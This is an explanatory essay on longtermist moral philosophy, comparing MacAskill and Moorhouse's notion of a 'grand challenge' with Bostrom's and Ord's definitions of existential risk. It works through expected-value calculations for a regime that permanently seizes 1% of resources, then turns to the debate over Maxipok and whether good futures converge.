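# Non-drastic grand challenges: why the permanent loss of a small share of resources can be a priority

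## What a grand challenge is, and how it differs from an existential risk

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) defines a grand challenge as a development, such as a new technology or a shift in political power, whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The term comes out of longtermism, a family of views in moral philosophy according to which the far-future effects of present choices matter a great deal, perhaps more than anything else about those choices. Longtermists have mostly worked on existential risks, which are roughly the chances that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. Many existential risks are grand challenges, and so are some much smaller threats.

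One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime (a government that seeks control over all of its subjects' lives and tolerates no opposition) permanently seize 1% of all resources. If the other 99% went on just as it would have done, most of the people who ever live might hardly notice the loss. Extinction would leave nobody alive, so it isn't obvious why anyone would rank the two near each other.

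Part of the answer is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they refuse, the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century is 1%. If they agree, it falls to zero, but the new government brings lasting authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity, which make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. If extinction is worth 0 and the future without a world government is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, while agreeing gives a certain 95. Forming the world government is therefore the worse choice, even though it removes the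 danger of extinction, because a certain loss of 5% of the future's value outweighs a 1% chance of losing all of it.

Losing a small share of the future can matter a great deal partly because the future could be so large. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. He calculated that, on that estimate, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Bostrom meant this as a reason to put existential risk first, but the same calculation applies to a share of the future. One percent of 10¹⁶ lives is a hundred trillion, so anyone persuaded by the original calculation has some reason to care who governs them.

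### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

An existential risk, as Bostrom defines it, threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. A loss short of extinction must therefore be both permanent and very large to count. In his earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), he applied the test of permanence to a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, calling it extremely horrible but "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. The 1% regime never ends, but the loss it causes is too small to qualify.

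Bostrom's later scheme sorts risks by scope, from one person to all or almost all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks rank highest on both. The 1% regime is hard to place in this scheme because it lasts through all future generations and crushes its own subjects, but humanity as a whole easily endures it. Since it is permanent but not drastic, it falls outside the definition of an existential risk.

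The permanent loss of a small share of resources also falls outside Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He includes the "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A civilisation that keeps 99% of its resources for other purposes is very different from such a dystopia.

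Both definitions rely on the idea of potential, which is hard to define. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already illustrated the difficulty with the example of a regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover is an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, it is unclear in what sense the loss was permanent. If it is not one, the concept excludes an event that people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe without reference to potential, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

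Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, turned this proposal into a formula. Slightly simplified, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)].

Here E(before) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(after) is its expected value if the event happens, and E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, and α is the "large fraction" of it that a catastrophe must destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α, says 50% would also be reasonable, and leaves the threshold vague because the concept is vague.

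Greaves leans towards a version of the definition in which "if the event happens" covers only what the event causes. Suppose that a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to remove, and that its subjects find this out years later. An observer who learned of the discovery would sharply lower their estimate of the future's value, but the discovery did not cause the loss. On this version, the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

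### The definition of a grand challenge

The full definition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses expected value, but on a different scale. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works with everyone else to produce the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between these two outcomes. If extinction is 0 and the ideal civilisation is 1,000, the threshold is one point.

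The 0.1% threshold is numerically 500 times lower than Greaves's 50% and 900 times lower than the 90%, but the percentages are of different things. Greaves takes a fraction of the future's expected value, while MacAskill and Moorhouse take a fraction of what an ideal future would be worth. If the future has an expected value of 200 on the thousand-point scale, an event that destroys half of that value removes 100 points, which is 100 times the one-point threshold for a grand challenge rather than 500 times. The lower the expected value, the closer the two standards are. Even so, the bar for a grand challenge is low, and the category includes problems of very unequal size. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. That risk could share the label with a problem a hundredth as important.

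The threshold also applies to how much difference decisions make, not to how bad the event would be. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of empty space itself, began in a remote galaxy long ago and is now spreading towards Earth. That would be an existential risk but not a grand challenge, because nobody could do anything about it. In this respect, "grand challenge" is the narrower concept. But it covers opportunities as well as dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the sharing-out of a new material abundance, because handling it well could make the future better than it would otherwise have been. They don't specify which responses to a development to compare. The gap between the best and worst responses will usually be wider than the gap between a good response and what people would have done anyway, so a borderline case may qualify on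 the first comparison and fail on the second.

An expected value depends on probabilities and a measure of value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse specify both. The probabilities are evidential, meaning they express how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. They are the probabilities an idealised observer would assign at the time of the challenge. A technology could therefore be a grand challenge even if every government dismissed it, and it would still have been one if things turned out well by luck. The measure of value is the correct one or, if none is correct, the one that people would prefer on reflection.

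With these choices, whether a development counts as a grand challenge doesn't depend on anyone's mistakes, but no one can settle the question simply by applying the definition. Two careful people who disagree about ethics, or about how strong some evidence is, will list different grand challenges. The 0.1% figure is also more precise than any estimate of the far future can be, so it is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

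### Three ways in which the concept is broader

MacAskill and Moorhouse name three ways grand challenges differ from existential risks, and they use the 1% regime to illustrate the difference in size. Grand challenges include developments that affect the future in non-drastic ways. Including these lowers the threshold and also avoids relying on the word "drastic", which never had an agreed meaning. In a forum discussion of the survey *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one commenter observed that some respondents seemed to start counting a loss as drastic at 30% and others at 50%, while some longtermists regard a future with 90% of the possible value as practically a complete success. The commenter suggested asking people what fraction of the future's value they expected to be lost. Answers to that question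 could reflect a loss of 1%, which a yes-or-no question about drastic loss would miss.

Another difference is that whether something is a grand challenge depends on how probable different futures are, not just on which are possible. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity's extinction, with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover and is worth nothing under the regime. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on one natural reading humanity has kept its full potential, but the future's expected value has dropped from 100 to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such a stable global regime as a grand challenge even if a successful revolution remains possible.

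This second difference separates grand challenges from existential risks as Bostrom and Ord define them, in terms of potential. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord, as well as Greaves, had already defined existential risk in terms of expected value years earlier, for the same reason. Compared with their definitions, only the size of the loss that counts is new.

The last difference is that the concept of a grand challenge does not assume that the long-term future matters. Ord includes the long term in his definition of existential risk, and Bostrom holds that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because they would destroy the future. For someone who values only the next few decades, a grand challenge is whatever significantly alters the expected value of those decades. That person would surely still count an engineered pandemic as a grand challenge, but not the ownership of distant galaxies.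 Nearly all the harm from a permanent 1% regime would also come after those decades, so that example is fully persuasive only to people who give weight to the long-term future.

### How the term developed

MacAskill used the phrase "grand challenge" before it was defined with a number. He applied it, in a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, to "hard-to-reverse decisions with important and long-lasting consequences" that humanity would have to make, or fail to make, during an explosion in technological capability. His examples included what rights to give digital beings, who controls an automated military and how to govern a race for resources in space. The note dates from the first weeks of 2024. It set a deadline of 11 February for job applications, and a forum post of 3 March 2024, *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, refers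 to his announcement as recent.

The note defined a grand challenge as a decision. By March 2025 the definition had changed to a development that calls for decisions, with the 0.1% threshold and its accompanying scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse used the concept then to argue against the common view among people who expect superintelligent AI that everything depends on whether developers can align such systems with human interests. In January 2026 MacAskill and Assadi kept the threshold but replaced "developments" with "events". They proposed that people with a long view should work on grand challenges, in opposition to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In their account, fear of nuclear winter drew attention to human extinction, Bostrom widened the concern to existential risk, and they would now widen it again. They do not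 deny that reducing existential risk is important.

### What "all resources" means

The size of the loss in the 1% example depends enormously on what "all resources" means. It could mean today's world economy. One per cent of that is about the output of a single middle-sized rich country, and some repressive governments already control as much. People have good reasons to oppose these governments, but few would consider any one of them nearly as serious as extinction.

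The phrase could also mean everything that Earth-originating life will ever be able to reach. MacAskill and Assadi estimate this at roughly 10²² star systems, 1% of which is about 10²⁰.

The long-term argument needs this second reading. If civilisation spreads through space, a regime that kept only 1% of the present economy would have its share shrink almost to nothing as everyone else's holdings grew. Even a regime that held the Solar System forever would have only one part in 10²² of the reachable resources, far below the threshold of one part in a thousand. The 1% has to be a fraction of all the matter and energy that anyone will ever use, and that total has to be vast. If civilisation stayed on Earth, 1% of the resources it used would be trivial compared with the ideal at the top of the scale, at least if value grows in proportion to resources.

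The two readings are connected. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that groups might divide up space in rough proportion to the power each has when settlement begins. A regime with 1% of the world's power at that moment could then end up with about 1% of everything, while a regime that held the same share a few centuries earlier or later would get far less.

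## How to calculate what the loss of 1% costs

Even if a regime takes 1% of everything that anyone will ever use, the future does not automatically become 1% worse. The cost also depends on what other people would have done with those resources, what the regime does with them, how long it keeps them, and how much anyone could have done to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the example in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and give no figures for any of these. The following formula does not appear in their paper, but it follows from their definition if value is proportional to resources:

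loss = p × d × s × (u − r)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the share of all resources that the regime seizes, in this example 1%.
- u is the value that each unit of those resources would produce without the regime.
- r is the value that each unit produces under the regime.
- d is the expected fraction of the future for which the regime holds its share, once it has seized it.
- p is how far good handling lowers the chance of a seizure. If it brings the chance down from 15% to 5%, p is 0.1.

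On the scale for u and r, 1 is the best possible use of a resource and 0 is extinction. If every resource went to its best use, the future would be worth 1 in total, so the threshold for a grand challenge is 0.001, or 0.1%.

The seized resources would produce s × u without the regime and s × r under it, so the loss is s × (u − r). If the regime eventually falls, only a fraction d of that value is lost. Good handling changes only the probability of a seizure, so the difference it makes to expected value is p × d × s × (u − r).

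Strictly, d is a fraction of the resources that people use over the whole future, not of the years. A regime that falls halfway through history has a d well below a half if most of civilisation's growth comes later. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord says that an effect that doesn't last forever can be represented as fading gradually, or as staying at full strength for a set period and then stopping. d can stand for either, because only the total matters here. Ord suggests calling an effect "lasting" if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he grants that any cut-off is arbitrary.

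### Four cases

The table keeps s at 1% and d at 1, meaning that the regime never falls.

| p | u | r | Loss | Size relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% | ten times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1% | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01% | one tenth |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1% | equal |

Most people probably take "1% of all resources" to mean 1% of everything worth having, as in the top row. This assumes that everyone else would have used the resources perfectly, that the regime gets nothing of value out of them, and that good handling prevents a seizure that was otherwise certain. If other people would have achieved only a tenth of what was possible, the loss falls to exactly the threshold. If good handling also lowers the chance of a seizure by only ten percentage points, the loss falls to a tenth of the threshold.

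A sufficiently bad regime brings the loss back up to 0.1%. If r is −0.9, the regime's use of its resources is nearly as bad as the best use would be good, perhaps because it creates suffering on a huge scale. The gap between u and r is then 1 instead of 0.1.

When s is 1%, the product p × d × (u − r) has to reach a tenth for the example to qualify. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the technology "might" enable a seizure, which suggests a p below 1, but they don't say how far below. Whether the permanent 1% regime is a grand challenge therefore depends on values they leave unstated. u − r can also exceed 1. In a forum discussion of Ord's framework, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill assumes for simplicity a best and a worst possible future and lets the average value of the future fall anywhere between 100% and −100%. If u and r can range as widely, u − r could be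 as high as 2, and losing 1% of resources could reduce the future's value by 2% of an ideal future's value.

Multiplying separately estimated averages can give the wrong answer, because the expected value of a product is not usually the product of the expected values. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) give this warning in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, where they use a similar product to value an event: how much some feature of the world matters per unit of time, how long it lasts, and how much of its duration is due to the event. The problem matters for the 1% regime if the worst regimes are also the most durable or the least durable.

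Suppose p = 0.2, u = 0.1, and two kinds of regime are equally likely. One holds its share forever and uses it terribly (d = 1, r = −0.9), while the other holds its share for a tenth of the future and produces nothing (d = 0.1, r = 0). Calculating the loss from each and then averaging gives 0.101%, just over the threshold. Multiplying by the average of d and the average of u − r instead gives about 0.06%, which is below it. If the durations are swapped, so that the terrible regime is the short-lived one, the correct figure is only 0.02%, although the separate averages are the same.

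### Surviving and Flourishing

The value of 0.1 for u comes from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series on how good the future is likely to be. It distinguishes two ways of improving the future. One is to increase *Surviving*, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and the other is to increase *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is roughly Surviving × Flourishing.

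In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive this product by writing the expected value of the long-term future as the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if we survive, and the second is the chance of not surviving multiplied by the value if we don't. They define not surviving as a future whose value is all but guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the second term adds almost nothing. They also assume that nobody can now change the chance of surviving in later centuries, so they leave that chance out when comparing actions.

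MacAskill says his own views are close to Surviving being above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the remaining risk of catastrophe would add 0.02. Leaving that risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

Flourishing can stand in for u if other people would have used the seized resources about as well as they use resources on average. The match is rough because the two scales have different maximums. MacAskill gives the value 1 to a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The top of the grand-challenge scale is an ideal civilisation, which is a more demanding standard. If the best feasible future is half as good as the ideal civilisation, a Flourishing of 10% corresponds to a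 u of 0.05, and every loss in the table calculated with r = 0 and u = 0.1 is halved.

A full calculation also multiplies the loss by Surviving, because a regime can't hold anything in a future where everyone has died. If Surviving is 80% and u is 0.1, even a certain and permanent seizure causes a loss of 0.08% if the regime merely wastes its share. So on figures close to MacAskill's own views, such a regime falls short of the threshold unless other people would have used those particular resources unusually well.

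But those figures are very uncertain. MacAskill and Trammell give a range of estimates they consider reasonable. At one end, Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, and the loss in value from certainly losing 1% of resources to a wasteful regime would be about 0.33%, over three times the threshold. At the other end, Surviving is 99% and Flourishing is 1%, and the loss in value would be about 0.01%. They lean towards the pessimistic end for Flourishing, where the loss falls furthest below the threshold.

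This is awkward because MacAskill uses a low figure for Flourishing to argue that improving the future deserves more attention. At 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, one more percentage point of Flourishing adds 0.008 to expected value, while one more point of Surviving adds only 0.001. But going from 10% to 11% makes the surviving future a tenth better, whereas keeping 1% of resources out of a regime's hands adds at most 0.0008 if the regime would have produced nothing with them. If people are going to use the future badly, changing how they use it could add a lot of value, but the loss of a typical 1% of it matters less.

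### Comparison with a risk of extinction

Under simple assumptions, the loss can be expressed as an equivalent extinction risk, which is easier to grasp than a thousandth of an ideal civilisation. If r is 0 and humanity is otherwise nearly certain to survive, losing 1% of resources for sure reduces the expected value of the long-term future as much as adding one percentage point of extinction risk. After the seizure, the other 99% of resources still produce u per unit, so the future is worth 0.99u. With the added extinction risk, there is a 99% chance of a future worth u, so the expected value is also 0.99u.

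The value of u affects both losses equally, so it doesn't change how they compare, but it does affect whether either passes the threshold. If u is 0.02, each loss is 0.02% and neither qualifies. Someone who dismisses the 1% regime because people will probably waste most of the future anyway should also dismiss the long-term effect of a percentage point of extinction risk. They could still care more about extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

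Ord reaches a more general version of this result. He represents the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value. He calls a proportional increase in the height of the whole curve an "enhancement" and a proportional decrease a "diminution". Reducing near-term existential risk also multiplies the expected value of the whole future by some factor. The better choice between an enhancement and a reduction in risk is therefore the one with the larger factor, however long or valuable the future turns out to be.

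In Ord's example, where survival is less certain, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. At that level of risk, one percentage point of survival is worth as much as 1.25% of resources, so the certain loss of 1% of resources is equivalent to a drop of 0.8 of a percentage point in the chance of survival.

The comparison also requires the regime's share to stay constant as civilisation grows. A regime with a fixed territory would instead lower Ord's curve by a constant amount, which he calls a "loss" rather than a diminution. Both remove more value if the future lasts longer, but only a diminution removes more as civilisation becomes more valuable.

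Other values of r give different results. If a regime gets half as much value from its 1% of resources as other people would have, the loss is as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk. If u is 0.1 and r is −0.9, the certain loss of 1% of resources is as bad as ten percentage points. The loss from extinction depends on how good the future would have been, while the loss from a terrible regime depends mostly on how badly it uses its resources.

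MacAskill and Trammell give a reason to doubt that u is the same on both sides, which is that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly run in other ways too. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a Flourishing of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a Flourishing of 1% and a 38% risk, so expected Flourishing is 10%. But if someone has prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and expected Flourishing drops to 1.9%. Preventing extinction is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% average implied.

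That argument favours work against the 1% regime only if the correction is smaller for the regime than for the other loss, and nobody has shown that it is. A world in which a totalitarian government can permanently seize 1% of everything is also unlikely to be well run, so the same kind of correction probably applies to both losses.

MacAskill and Trammell also point out that other life might replace humanity. They think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. They also think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we did not. Human extinction would then destroy less than the full value of the future. If successors recovered half of that value, a guaranteed loss of 1% of resources to a regime that produced nothing of value would be as bad as two percentage points of human extinction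 risk, instead of one.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many actions change both the chance of catastrophe and the quality of the future that follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula for separating these effects. MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money under their control. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in the two cases, and Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future if humanity does avoid it. Counting a future after a catastrophe as worth 0, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb splits the difference between them into two parts:

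PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The second part, Px(Kx − Kb), is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. P and K play the same roles as Surviving and Flourishing. Preventing a 1% regime leaves P unchanged and raises K by p × d × s × (u − r), so all of its benefit is trajectory impact.

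In the example of the world government and the bioterrorists, which MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, the two impacts have opposite signs. With refusal as the baseline, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total: 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

A follower of Maxipok would count only the gain of 0.01, and so would form the government. If the future without the government achieves a tenth of what an ideal civilisation would, the net loss is 0.004 on the grand-challenge scale. That is four times the threshold, so the decision would be a grand challenge even if we are pessimistic about how people will use the future.

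The 5% figure is illustrative, and the result depends on it. Forming the government is the better choice only if the permanent loss is below 1%. The example also includes extinction risk only in the present century, whereas the loss from the government is permanent. If bioterrorists would pose the same 1% risk every century and the government would remove it every time, the chance of surviving without the government would fall to about 94% after six centuries, and forming it would be better despite the 5% loss. Anyone applying the formula to a real institution would have to estimate how long the danger would last as carefully as how long the institution would.

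The arithmetic shows that Maxipok can recommend the worse option. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, objected that Maxipok is a heuristic and "never going to give the right answer 100% of the time". How much the example counts against Maxipok depends on how often the rule errs, and on whether people who also weighed trajectory impact would choose better in practice. The arithmetic can't show either.

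### Which ways of handling a development to compare

The value of p depends on which two ways of handling a development one compares, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Suppose a new technology gives a regime a 40% chance of seizing 1% of resources forever if governments handle it as badly as possible, 15% if they do what they probably would anyway, and 5% if they handle it as well as possible. Let u be 0.5 and r be 0. Comparing the best handling with the worst gives a p of 0.35 and a difference of 0.175%, which passes the threshold. Comparing the best handling with the likely one gives a p of 0.1 and a difference of 0.05%, which fails.

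The related papers suggest different choices. MacAskill and colleagues measure an event against "the salient alternative or status quo", which suggests the smaller difference. *Against Maxipok* describes grand challenges as events whose surrounding decisions "could alter" expected value by 0.1%, and "could" fits the larger difference better. The definition makes more sense if it covers the decisions of everyone involved. MacAskill and Assadi use wasted time or money as a baseline, which makes sense for judging one person's action but can't be the right comparison for a grand challenge. Almost no individual shifts the odds of a seizure by even a hundredth of a percentage point, so hardly anything would qualify.

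In the forum discussion, Ord said he prefers to draw a separate trajectory for each option and compare them directly, rather than assume a default and subtract it from the others. For the 1% regime, that would mean estimating the value of the future under each way of handling the technology and publishing all the estimates. People could then see whether the example passes on every comparison or only on the most favorable one.

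Ord also argues that a proportional improvement counts as permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise, and that reducing existential risk meets this condition more easily because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. Similarly, if good handling of one technology stops a 1% regime but another regime seizes the same share a decade later by other means, almost nothing has changed in the long run. The p in the formula therefore has to be the fall in the chance that any such regime ends up with the share, which may be much smaller than the fall in the chance that a regime gets it through this particular technology.

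The result also depends on what counts as a single development. If ten technologies each helped regimes seize resources, and handling each one well added 0.02% to expected value, none would be a grand challenge alone. If the ten counted as one development, handling it well would add 0.2%, twice the threshold.

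## Whether possible futures fall into two groups or vary by degrees

The calculations so far assume that the value of the future can fall by 1% and stay there. A defender of Maxipok can deny this by arguing that nearly every possible future may be either almost worthless or close to the best. A regime that seized 1% of resources would then either make the whole future almost worthless, which would be an existential catastrophe, or make almost no difference in the long run. Either way, a separate category for smaller losses would be unnecessary.

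### Bostrom's case for Maxipok

Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first starts from an argument about delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each one. On those assumptions, each second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

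Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. People today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, which is very little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last, while never settling the stars would lose all of their resources. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. He thought that many other moral views support the same conclusion, provided they add up value across people and don't heavily discount the future. For utilitarians who care mainly about people already alive, speed matters too, because if progress is slow, those people will die before they can benefit.

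Bostrom introduced Maxipok in *Existential Risks* (2002) and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. But he called it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because people have other moral ends too.

In his 2003 argument, Bostrom compared safety only with speed, not with how well people use the stars once they get there, because he assumed only that future lives would be worth living. By his arithmetic, if the stars stay usable for a billion years, wasting 1% of them throughout loses as much as leaving all of them empty for 10 million years. The reasoning that makes a decade's delay trivial therefore gives no grounds for dismissing a permanent 1% loss.

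### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that Bostrom's argument supports something broader than Maxipok. He distinguished the immediate benefits of a good act, such as curing a child's blindness, from two kinds of longer-term effect. An act can speed up development, or it can change the world's trajectory, meaning the general course of its wealth, technology, culture and happiness over time. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so, so his work mostly sped up development. The US Constitution could easily have been different and is now hard to alter, so writing it changed the trajectory. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. Later writers often use the term only for lasting changes other than preventing such a catastrophe, such as stopping a 1% regime.

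Slightly condensed, his version of Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, and so is the expected value of the future.
2. What matters most is therefore to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
3. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. What it is best to do therefore depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

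Beckstead objected that step 4 doesn't follow. The size of the future is a reason to improve it in any lasting way, not only by reducing existential risk. Bostrom had given reasons to rank risk reduction above immediate benefits and faster development, but not above other trajectory changes. Beckstead suggested that step 3 should instead say that some actions change the trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, and step 4 that the best action depends mainly on those changes. He admitted that this conclusion is less focused, but it is also harder to reject because it leaves open whether existential risk matters most.

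Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and helps nobody. He added that the concept of existential risk already covers the worst trajectory changes, such as permanent entrapment in a radically bad state. In the passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he said the concept helps most when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". If plausible futures vary continuously, he thought, people need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the "optimal track" over time.

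In the same reply, Bostrom conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees in some scenarios, and that the value of the long-term future might vary with them. A regime's share of resources can vary in the same way. He and Beckstead therefore disagreed more about how much such cases matter than about whether they exist. Beckstead replied that the size of the future alone can't show that reducing existential risk comes first unless we can be highly confident that civilisations converge on a near-best outcome.

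Extinction does fit Bostrom's picture. MacAskill agrees that the length of the future is plausibly binary, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions. But he thinks the future's average value could vary by degrees, so a focus on "drastic" changes makes sense for its length but not for its quality. He also thinks a truly empty future is improbable. In a forum comment, he put the chance of an event before 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects civilisation's long-term value at over 50%. The second figure includes AI systems taking control from humanity, which might destroy nearly all of the future's value, so it is weak evidence that smaller changes are common.

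### What Dichotomy says

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. It concerns how much difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, that difference has a substantial chance of being near zero, a substantial chance of falling in a narrow range of high values, and very little chance of falling in between. This remains true whatever anyone does, so people can move probability from the low group to the high one but can't produce a future outside both.

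A precise version of Maxipok says that, in decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact, which is the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%.

The argument from Dichotomy to Maxipok adds two assumptions. The first is that people can meaningfully change the probability of the low group, and the second is that differences in value within a group are very small compared with the gap between the groups. Suppose good futures are worth about 1, and people can cut the risk of catastrophe by at most one percentage point, for a gain of 0.01. Suppose also that good futures are so alike that improving them can add at most 0.0002. An action with 90% of the best possible impact is then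 worth at least 0.009. At most 0.0002 of that comes from improving good futures, so at least 0.0088 comes from reducing the risk, which is 88% of the largest possible gain from reducing it. Following Maxipok in this world therefore sacrifices very little value.

Without Dichotomy, the last step of the argument fails. If an action can make futures in which humanity survives much better or worse, it may be among the best available even if it does nothing to reduce existential risk.

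The example also shows that the differences between good futures must be small compared with the changes in probability that people can actually bring about, not just compared with the gap between 0 and 1. A future in which a regime wastes 1% of resources might be worth 0.99 instead of 1. Most people would put both futures in the good group, but the difference between them equals the benefit of cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the best available project cuts that risk by only a tenth of a point, it gains 0.001. A project that makes the seizure of 1% of resources ten percentage points less likely gains just as much.

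So to set the 1% regime aside, a defender of Maxipok needs a reason to think that it would change the final value by much less than 1%. Showing that the distribution has two peaks isn't enough. One possible reason is that value has a low upper limit that almost any surviving civilisation would reach, though Bostrom's own reason was convergence.

### Whether civilisations converge on good values

MacAskill and Assadi interpret the remark about an optimal track to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will eventually achieve, say, 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. Those figures are only illustrations, but they allow surviving civilisations to end up anywhere between 90% and 100%, a range ten times as wide as the loss from a 1% regime. That loss would be negligible only if civilisations converged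 much more closely.

MacAskill and Assadi test the idea by imagining that all power falls to one immortal dictator. Rivals and evolutionary pressures no longer constrain the dictator, so the future depends on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if learning what is good always changes a person's motives, a dictator who likes their present aims could choose not to learn it.

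This is a convincing reason to doubt that convergence is inevitable, but it doesn't refute Dichotomy by itself. A global dictator who spends everything on monuments produces a future worth close to zero, which belongs in the low group. The same dictator with 1% of resources is a harder case for Dichotomy. If everyone else uses their share well, the future is worth about 99% of the best, and the convergence argument holds only if that 1% loss is ruled out.

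A more sophisticated argument for convergence relies on how people spend money as they get richer. MacAskill and Assadi write a person's satisfaction as

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral ends. Each extra unit of x adds less than the last, while each unit of y adds about the same amount. Suppose f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is 0.001y. An extra unit of spending on oneself then adds 1/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 1,000. Someone with 500 units spends them all on themselves. Someone with a million keeps 1,000 and gives the other 99.9% to moral ends, even though they care very little about morality. If future people are rich enough, almost all resources could go to moral ends in this way.

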